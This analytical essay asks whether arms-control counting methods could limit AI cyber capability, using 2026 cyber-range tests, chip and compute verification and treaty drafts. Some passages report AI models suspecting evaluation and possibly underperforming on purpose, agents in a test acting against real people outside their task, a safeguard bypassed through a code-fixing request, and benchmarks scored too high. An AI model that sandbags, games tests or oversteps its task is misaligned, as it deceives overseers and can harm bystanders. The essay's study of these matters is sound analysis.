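New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits informally. On 6 February, the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a conference in Geneva that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate", according to RFE/RL. He was referring to China's growing arsenal. A more accurate rule for counting bombers would not have met his objection,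 which was that the treaty covered too few countries.

A broader survey also suggests that the counting rules were not the main problem. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements and found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They attribute the decline to lost trust between the major powers. These agreements covered many kinds of weapon and used many kinds of rule, so a flaw in one counting method could not easily explain the decline across all of them.

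Little has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When that period ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ["How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"], 2026).

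Both countries still have room to add warheads to existing missiles. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, claimed that the United States was not yet talking about increasing its warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use this spare room and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*, on the Russian state news site Vesti). In October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026) argued that the Trump administration would be right to add warheads to its missiles, but it does not show that the administration has done so.

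On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that it gave no timetable. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) pointed out that China has less reason to accept one while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'.

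#### A return to counting launchers

Two days after the summit, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis proposed going back to a cruder unit. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) suggests that each of the three presidents pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, as long as the other two do the same. Countries could count these by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspections, only a list from each country of the systems it included.

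| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | 3,748 |
| Russia | 540 | about 4,600 |
| China | about 492 | more than 600 |

The figures come from different years between 2022 and 2026, but they show why the unit matters. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, so an equal ceiling on warheads would require huge American cuts or allow a huge Chinese build-up. It has only 1.3 times as many launchers, and all three countries are already below 700. Counting launchers is cruder, but it makes an equal limit possible here because it leaves out most of the inequality.

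Lewis acknowledges that the proposal would not stop China from putting more warheads on its missiles, and that China's empty silos are hard to classify. If China loaded every launcher, its total would rise to about 642 and still be under the limit. Lewis presents the pledge as a way to gain time for talks. SALT I gained time in much the same way, and both sides used that time to add warheads.

### The proxies compared

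| Proxy | What was visible | Room for growth under a fixed count | How states adapted | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each cruiser, 1922 | Ships and guns; true weight less so | No limit on numbers | Built to the maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns | Tonnage limits in 1930 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Silos and submarines | Nearly sevenfold in warheads for Soviet heavy missiles | Added MIRVs; put larger missiles in old silos | Type rule and missile caps in 1979 |
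| Launchers by tested type, 1979 | Silos and flight tests | 3,280 to 8,200 warheads on 820 launchers | Added cruise missiles to bombers | Warhead limits in 1991 |
| Tanks, guns and aircraft, 1990 | Equipment at inspected bases | About a third per tank, from M60A1 to M1A1, on the US Army's index | Moved equipment east or to the navy; scrapped the oldest | Naval settlement in 1991; troop limits in 1992; 1999 revision never in force |
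| Attributed warheads, 1991 | Flight tests, bases and sampled missiles | Little on missiles; at least double on bombers | Left empty silos in the count | Actual missile loads in 2010 |
| Loaded missile warheads, with bombers as one, 2010 | Declared loads, checked by inspectors | None in missile warheads; 6 to 20 weapons per bomber | Kept spare room on missiles | None before expiry in 2026 |

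## Tests of AI systems and the things a treaty could count

States could see all of those proxies, though an inspector had to stand next to a missile to count its loaded warheads. For AI systems, a treaty might count the chips a state holds, the computing power it used to train a model, the named models that score above some level on a test, or the copies of a model running at one time. A rival could observe some of these far more easily than others. Test results from 2025 and 2026 partly show how closely each one tracks AI cyber capability.

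### What the network tests found

The fullest tests use a cyber range, a simulated network where a model must carry out an entire attack without help. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. None of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 finished it, and the best recorded run reached 22 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

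| Model | Reported in 2026 | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December | Zero Energy | none |
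| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs per model are too few to rank a model that finishes three above one that finishes two. If a model finishes three runs in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy is much harder to explain by chance.

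Zero Energy was also a harder target. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it and, unlike in earlier ranges, planted no weak path for a model to find. It still differs from real networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats, including that the network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on local machines, whereas most organisations depend on cloud services.

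### Chips held

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to missile silos. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised processors, which their owners keep in big buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might verify AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

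They also describe the best public attempt at a count. The research group Epoch AI used satellite pictures, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. An intelligence agency could probably do better, because Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

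New chips are easier to count than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, as START inspectors did with mobile missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten expect factory counts to keep working even if the number of chips needed for a violation keeps falling. They expect the search for hidden existing chips to fail first, because a small site looks like any other building. They also leave out ordinary gaming chips, which matter because capable models can run on them. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind the leading systems.

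The parties would also have to compare unlike chips. An "H100-equivalent" is a weighted score, usually based on how many operations each chip performs per second. Engineers can measure that speed, which makes it a much better coefficient than Admiral Jones's gun factor, but chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

However, a rival that can see the chips still learns little about AI cyber capability. The same processor can run a customer-service chatbot and, hours later, look for flaws in another state's software. A ceiling would therefore have to cover everything a state does with AI, and it would have to be extremely low to prevent hacking. By Zorz's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 such runs.

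#### The falling cost of a given score

A fixed number of chips also does more each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

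The number of warheads on Soviet heavy missiles grew nearly sevenfold in about ten years while the number of launchers was fixed. If the falling cost meant that each chip did proportionally more work, the work done by a fixed number of chips would grow by the same factor much sooner.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time for the same chips to do seven times as much |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months |
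| 13-fold | 9 months |

These times are probably too short for a chip ceiling, because part of the fall in cost comes from newer chips and price competition, neither of which helps a state with a fixed stock of hardware. The estimates also come mainly from general tests rather than hacking tests. But the closest available comparison for hacking shows a steep fall in cost too. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, and its successor solved it for 61 percent less.

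### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, and several draft agreements would cap it. Nobody outside the building can see this number. It depends on how many chips the owner uses, how fast they are and how long they run, and a satellite can show only the first of these. Suppose a state keeps 10,000 H100s at a site just small enough to escape reliable detection, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

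10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. A rival would have to start from the owner's declaration and check it, for example by rerunning parts of the declared training. Koopmanschap and Barten found this method in three of the eight proposals they reviewed. It requires access to the owner's computers, so it is more like inspecting the inside of a missile's nose cone than observing the missile in flight.

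Across generations of models, training compute is probably loosely correlated with AI cyber capability. AISI has suggested that hacking skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy, and developers have achieved those gains partly by training with more compute. But among models of similar size, cyber capability can also depend heavily on the choice of training data.

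In October 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, which means it failed twice as many tasks. The removal presumably changed the training compute very little. But the previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot's other improvements raised the score far more than the removal lowered it.

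Later training can shift the result further. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that developers trained from the same starting model. The starting model solved 19.68 percent of a set of hacking exercises, while the two models trained from it solved 4.79 percent and 23.40 percent. Such training usually takes a small fraction of the original compute, so a compute ceiling would hardly distinguish between the two.

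A developer may also acquire capability that someone else paid to train. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its earlier Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. If he is right, Moonshot's own training compute understates what went into the model.

A state can also make up for less training by letting a model work longer, and the extra computing would not count as training. AISI found that letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on its two earlier ranges improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator.

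### Named models above a test score

A treaty could list models by name, much as the CFE Treaty listed tank types. The parties would agree on a test and a passing score, and count every model that reached it. A rival can check any model that its developer sells or publishes. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 within about a week of its release, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The paper also reports that in a separate test on 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

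AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release is the closest thing in AI to watching a missile test from abroad, but it required OpenAI's cooperation. The same method does not work for a model that a state keeps to itself, because an army has no reason to cooperate. States had to test missiles in the open, where the other side could watch, but they can run thousands of tests on an AI model indoors.

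In June 2026 the United States restricted two AI models by name, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order within three weeks. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because someone got round a safeguard by asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws. If that was true, the order left equally capable models unrestricted.

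A list would also go out of date quickly. AISI has estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files, trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Nobody can recall the files once they are public, so a treaty that counted an open-weight model still couldn't count everyone who has a copy.

A model's name also doesn't determine what it can do. The AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and it completed six runs, up from three. With ten runs, some of that difference could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before. A treaty could borrow the idea behind SALT II's type rule and count every version of a model as soon as any version passed the test. For open models, that would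 include descendants that had become much worse at hacking, like the one in *Feyospace-v1*.

#### The same model in different scaffolds

A list of models leaves out the scaffold, which in some tests accounts for most of the performance. Michael Riegler and colleagues measured the scaffold's effect in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small enough for a laptop. They tested it on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws, each of a different kind, and some harmless code that looked suspicious.

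The full pipeline combined several copies of the model, each with a different role, with handmade parts: a conventional search for risky patterns in the code, a set of prepared test inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The team then switched off the handmade parts and scored the model in two ways. The model found none of the nine flaws under crash verification, which required its own inputs to make the program fail, and two under cited line, which required it only to point to the right place in the code.

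| Set-up | Flaws found, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 |
| Model without the handmade parts, by cited line | 2 |
| Model without the handmade parts, by crash verification | 0 |

The gap is large, but it comes from one weak model and one program far smaller than most real software. The team planted the program's nine flaws itself and revised the pipeline through five versions against them, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The team treats the experiment as a case study. Seven of the nine finds came from the prepared inputs and pattern search, and the only one credited to the model duplicated a find by another part of the pipeline. The experiment therefore shows how much ordinary security software can do in a system described as AI. The team never tried a strong model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a scaffold would add to one.

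For stronger models, Riegler and colleagues point to AgentFlow, a system by other researchers that searches automatically for better scaffolds. They report that pass rates on 89 tasks ranged from 20 to 80 percent across publicly ranked scaffolds around the same model. These were general command-line tasks, not hacking tasks. But AgentFlow also produced a scaffold that found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. That search took seven days on 192 chips, about 2 percent of the number a site must have for satellites to detect it reliably.

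Other studies find smaller effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a programming test in one scaffold and 55.4 percent in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of at most eight percentage points, most of which could be due to chance. *Beyond the Model* (2026) concludes that elaborate scaffolds generally help less as models improve, since a strong model can solve many tasks with a simple one.

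These results are reasonably consistent. The range from 20 to 80 percent compares the best scaffold with the worst, and a capable state would not use the worst. Zero Energy also suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold at the frontier, since changing the model turned complete failure into complete success. A list of models would probably be least accurate near the bottom, where a good scaffold can lift a low-scoring model over the line. The list would also miss differences in token use. Vats and Golev found that the choice of scaffold could change the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40-fold, even where it barely changed the pass rate.

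### Why a test score makes a weak limit

Tests become outdated faster than negotiators could replace them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. The model scored 39.0 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A treaty that counted models scoring above 50 percent would have included the model under the old version but not the new one.

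The models solved Zero Energy even sooner, the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The range had taken five months to build, and under a consensus rule like the CFE Treaty's, the owner of a model that had just passed could also delay agreement on a harder test.

Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve any of its hardest challenges. At the lower levels, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the challenges labelled easy, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones, so the labels did not match how difficult the challenges were for the model. A treaty that set its threshold at "hard" would depend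 on whoever assigned the labels.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" because it judged that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It does not use a cutoff score, and it relied on experts' attempts with the model as well as on benchmarks. A company can judge its own product this way, but a rival government would have to trust the company's judgement.

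#### Time horizons and the choice of curve

One way to avoid relying on outdated tests is to measure capability in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Hours seem a natural unit because they mean the same thing in Washington and Beijing, but estimates of how quickly time horizons grow have changed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of leading models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate implies eightfold growth and the second about 34-fold.

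AISI also has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and newer models solved nearly all of them even under a tight budget. Without that limit, the models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. For most tasks in the set, the human time is an expert's estimate, not a measurement.

The result depends on the statistical model as well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that popularised the measure. They took as their baseline a method that METR had also tried, which relates success to task length like this:

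log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the system solves a task, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the system's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A modest improvement could therefore raise an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, would take a much larger improvement.

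The General Board and Admiral Jones had the same problem when accounting for the age of cruisers, because a curve and a straight line gave different tonnages for the same fleet. Nguyen and Fithian can choose between their curves by checking which one better predicts results held back from the calculation. But a government near a treaty limit would have a reason to prefer whichever curve kept it under the limit.

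#### Scores that come out too low or too high

Under a treaty, a model's owner would want a low score. The owner could submit the model with a simple scaffold and a small budget, or train it to do badly on the agreed test. Riegler and colleagues describe any developer's measurement as a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may get better performance from the same model. They also cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests.

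To hide its strength in a test, a model has to recognise the test, and models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. Those evaluations tested the model's behaviour, not its hacking, and suspicion alone does not mean that a model holds back. But an inspector could not easily tell a weak model from one that was hiding its strength. START's negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles that a state might test with too few warheads, and they set a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight. AI has no equally good physical measure.

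Scores can also be too high. Many hacking tests count a task as solved when the model produces a secret text hidden in the target. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,400 attempts by six models and found that the models sometimes produced this text without a demonstrated break-in. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' pipeline scored 100 percent because it had read comments in the program's code that named the flaws.

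Automatic graders also make errors. In another experiment, Riegler's team tried 225 times to get each of two models to give harmful help. AI graders judged that Claude Sonnet 4 complied in 40 percent of the attempts and GPT-4o in 61 percent. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figures at 0 and 46 percent. One person's reading is also imperfect, but the automatic scores made a very large difference between the models look moderate.

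The tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Counting tanks carried no such risk, and a state might reasonably refuse to let a rival run such tests on its territory.

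### Running copies

The number of copies of a model running at one time would come closest to measuring how much hacking a state can do at once, but it is also the hardest number to observe. A copy leaves no outward trace, and its owner can start or stop it within minutes. A cloud company can keep records of what its customers run, but a state with its own computers would have to open them to inspectors.

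The parties would first have to agree on what a copy is. One set of chips can serve many users at once from a single loaded model, and one copy may work several times faster than another. Counting tokens would avoid some of these problems, but a large model uses more computing per token than a small one and usually does better work.

The number of copies matters a lot for models that succeed only some of the time. The table shows the chance that at least one run succeeds, assuming that runs are independent and failed attempts do not alert the defenders.

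| Success rate of a single run | With 5 copies | With 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as for Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 41% | 88% |
| 20%, as for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 | 67% | 99% |
| 30%, as for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | 83% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, 20 copies of Kimi K3 would do better than a single copy of any model that had finished The Last Ones by May. Both assumptions are generous to the attacker. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, although *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) argues that an operator can reduce this problem by running the model in several scaffolds. Defenders can also detect attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described AI attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect.

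A limit on chips would indirectly cap the number of copies, but only very loosely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, which would rent four or five AI chips at $2.50 an hour each. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could run more than 2,000 such attacks at once. Within a year, the same site could probably run several times as many.

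Running more copies of a model does not help if the model cannot do the task at all. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the results give no reason to think that a thousand more attempts would have produced a success. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt, so one copy was enough.

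## Proposed AI agreements and models of when they would hold

The United States and China have not agreed to limit chips, training compute, named models or running copies, but they have started to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to hold a new round of safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the first session that September, while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The two presidents then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

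They did promise further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI of any kind, where the Chinese government writes "AI". The US government says the presidents also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side explained how that would work.

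None of this sets numerical limits. It resembles the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think such measures may suit the present better than limits, since governments are still working out what they want from military AI. Numerical limits appear only in drafts by researchers.

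### What the drafts would count

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the one with the strictest compute limit is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. Their draft has these rules:

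- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule within weeks but would need years to break the ban. The 10²⁴ limit is also low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

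This would limit general capability. The draft mentions cyberattacks only as one of the harms AI might cause, and it would let people keep running existing models, including ones that are good at hacking. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty must control running models as well as training them, which would take more invasive measures. Models that can break into a defended test network already exist.

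Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with strict limits on training, one at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷. The highest of these limits is a hundred times the lowest, which suggests that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Two of the proposals also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. A speed cap could restrict how many copies of a model run at once, so it would come closer to limiting hacking than a training cap does.

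Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, combines a count with a pause. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. The plan would track 98.5 percent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief outside summary. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million frontier chips would go untracked, enough for 30 sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

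Other researchers have studied how to verify a rule without specifying the rule. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their methods would apply to computing in general and could be used to verify a rule about hacking.

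*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the clearest example of a cyber limit. Under this rule, a developer would have to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Baker offers it as the kind of rule states might want, without endorsing it.

| Proposal | What it would count or check | Does it limit cyber capability? |
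|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training operations and chips per cluster | Only as a side effect |
| Plan A, as Gan summarises it | Declared computing power, chips and audited clusters | Only as part of general capability |
| Harack and colleagues | Compliance with whatever computing rules states choose | Only if states write such a rule |
| Baker's example | A model's score on a cyber benchmark | Yes |

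The one rule that names cyber capability depends on a test score, so it has all the weaknesses of such scores. Physical counts are more reliable but are a poor measure of hacking capability.

### Is a crude count a mistake?

Lamberth and Scharre argue for regulating what outsiders can see. For example, if states worry about swarms of small drones that pick their own human targets, they could ban all armed small drones, because outsiders cannot check the software. The treaty would then also ban some drones that cannot pick their own targets, much as SALT II counted single-warhead missiles as MIRVed.

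They also think a limit on computing power could survive some smuggling, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a state that smuggles in a hundred gains little. But this argument applies only to training. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and a finished model can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. A treaty against hacking has to account for leaked models being run on relatively few chips.

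Baker's case rests on the record of nuclear inspection. The strongest version of the International Atomic Energy Agency's system has had no known major failure. Under an earlier version, inspectors looked mainly at declared sites and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. After this was discovered in 1991, governments gave the agency wider powers.

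Baker concludes from this that states should start with an incomplete system for AI and make it easy to tighten. Baker is optimistic only about training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and only if engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real contest is over industrial inputs such as chip factories, electricity and engineers. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector who counted the inventory before and after would find no change. They disclose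 that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of their paper and that the ideas in it came from a conversation with the model.

The example applies more to hacking than to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above a certain scale, whatever its purpose, so the noon email doesn't affect their count. A limit on hacking has to either distinguish hacking from other uses or restrict every use.

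But the argument proves less than Dodge and Hochberg want, because uranium is also dual-use and states have counted it for decades. They reply that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s spread technology and training that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes, but that is a reason to count carefully. They also say that computing power is not open to inspections or ceilings, yet they recommend strict American controls on chips, cloud access and chips already abroad. To enforce those controls, which they admit currently leak, the United States would have to track much the same hardware without China's help.

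Their stronger objection is about trust. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and the Chinese government to ignore it whenever that served its interests. Better inspection might settle this, but a better unit of counting would not.

### What an inspector would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, argued in 2020 that a main reason arms control is rare is that the transparency a state needs to show that it is complying may also expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is enough to catch cheating and still safe to allow.

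Satellite counts of silos and inspections with covered re-entry vehicles met both conditions. Baker notes that START I still let a state suspend almost all verification in a crisis while it dispersed its forces to keep them safe.

There may be no such level for AI cyber capability. A computer that an army uses for hacking probably holds its list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, and a flaw is worth much less once the target knows about it. An inspector with access to the machine could also learn how to break into it. Even a test would reveal secrets, because showing that a model can't defeat a certain defence requires running it against that defence, which tells the model's owner something about the methods of the rival who supplied the test.

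Chow reports that former American officials value the AI talks for what the United States could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is also why China might hesitate.

Harack and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off with hardware. Each side would install simple verification devices in its data centres, and both would build and check a shared data centre to process the results, which should reveal whether a state kept a rule and nothing else. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will be among the users and will want secrecy. But they expect only limited verification of AI inside weapons, even after five years of effort. A military hacking unit falls somewhere between the two cases, since it may work in an ordinary data centre but needs as much secrecy as a weapons laboratory.

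### Gan's clock

If inspection is possible, it also has to be fast enough. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rivals could sustain a pause in AI development when either might cheat.

The model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. Both stop trying to build more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, twice its original lag. This is because 81 percent of its progress at the start comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and as the gap closes there is less left to pick up. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research goes at a steady speed:

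catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and u is the speed of borrowing divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the start. The full model sets δ at 10.6 percent and lets research speed up over time.

The leader has those 12 months to notice and respond, but that time shrinks as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap sooner.

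The next step is a game in which each country decides whether to cheat. Gan gives the outcomes these values:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A cheater who gets caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Pausing is at least as good when p is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. Fairly modest monitoring is therefore enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway at that threshold would still have a 68 percent chance of success.

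Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would uncover an ongoing breach, and w the window in months. The chance of catching a cheater in time is:

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

To reach 32 percent, m × w must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

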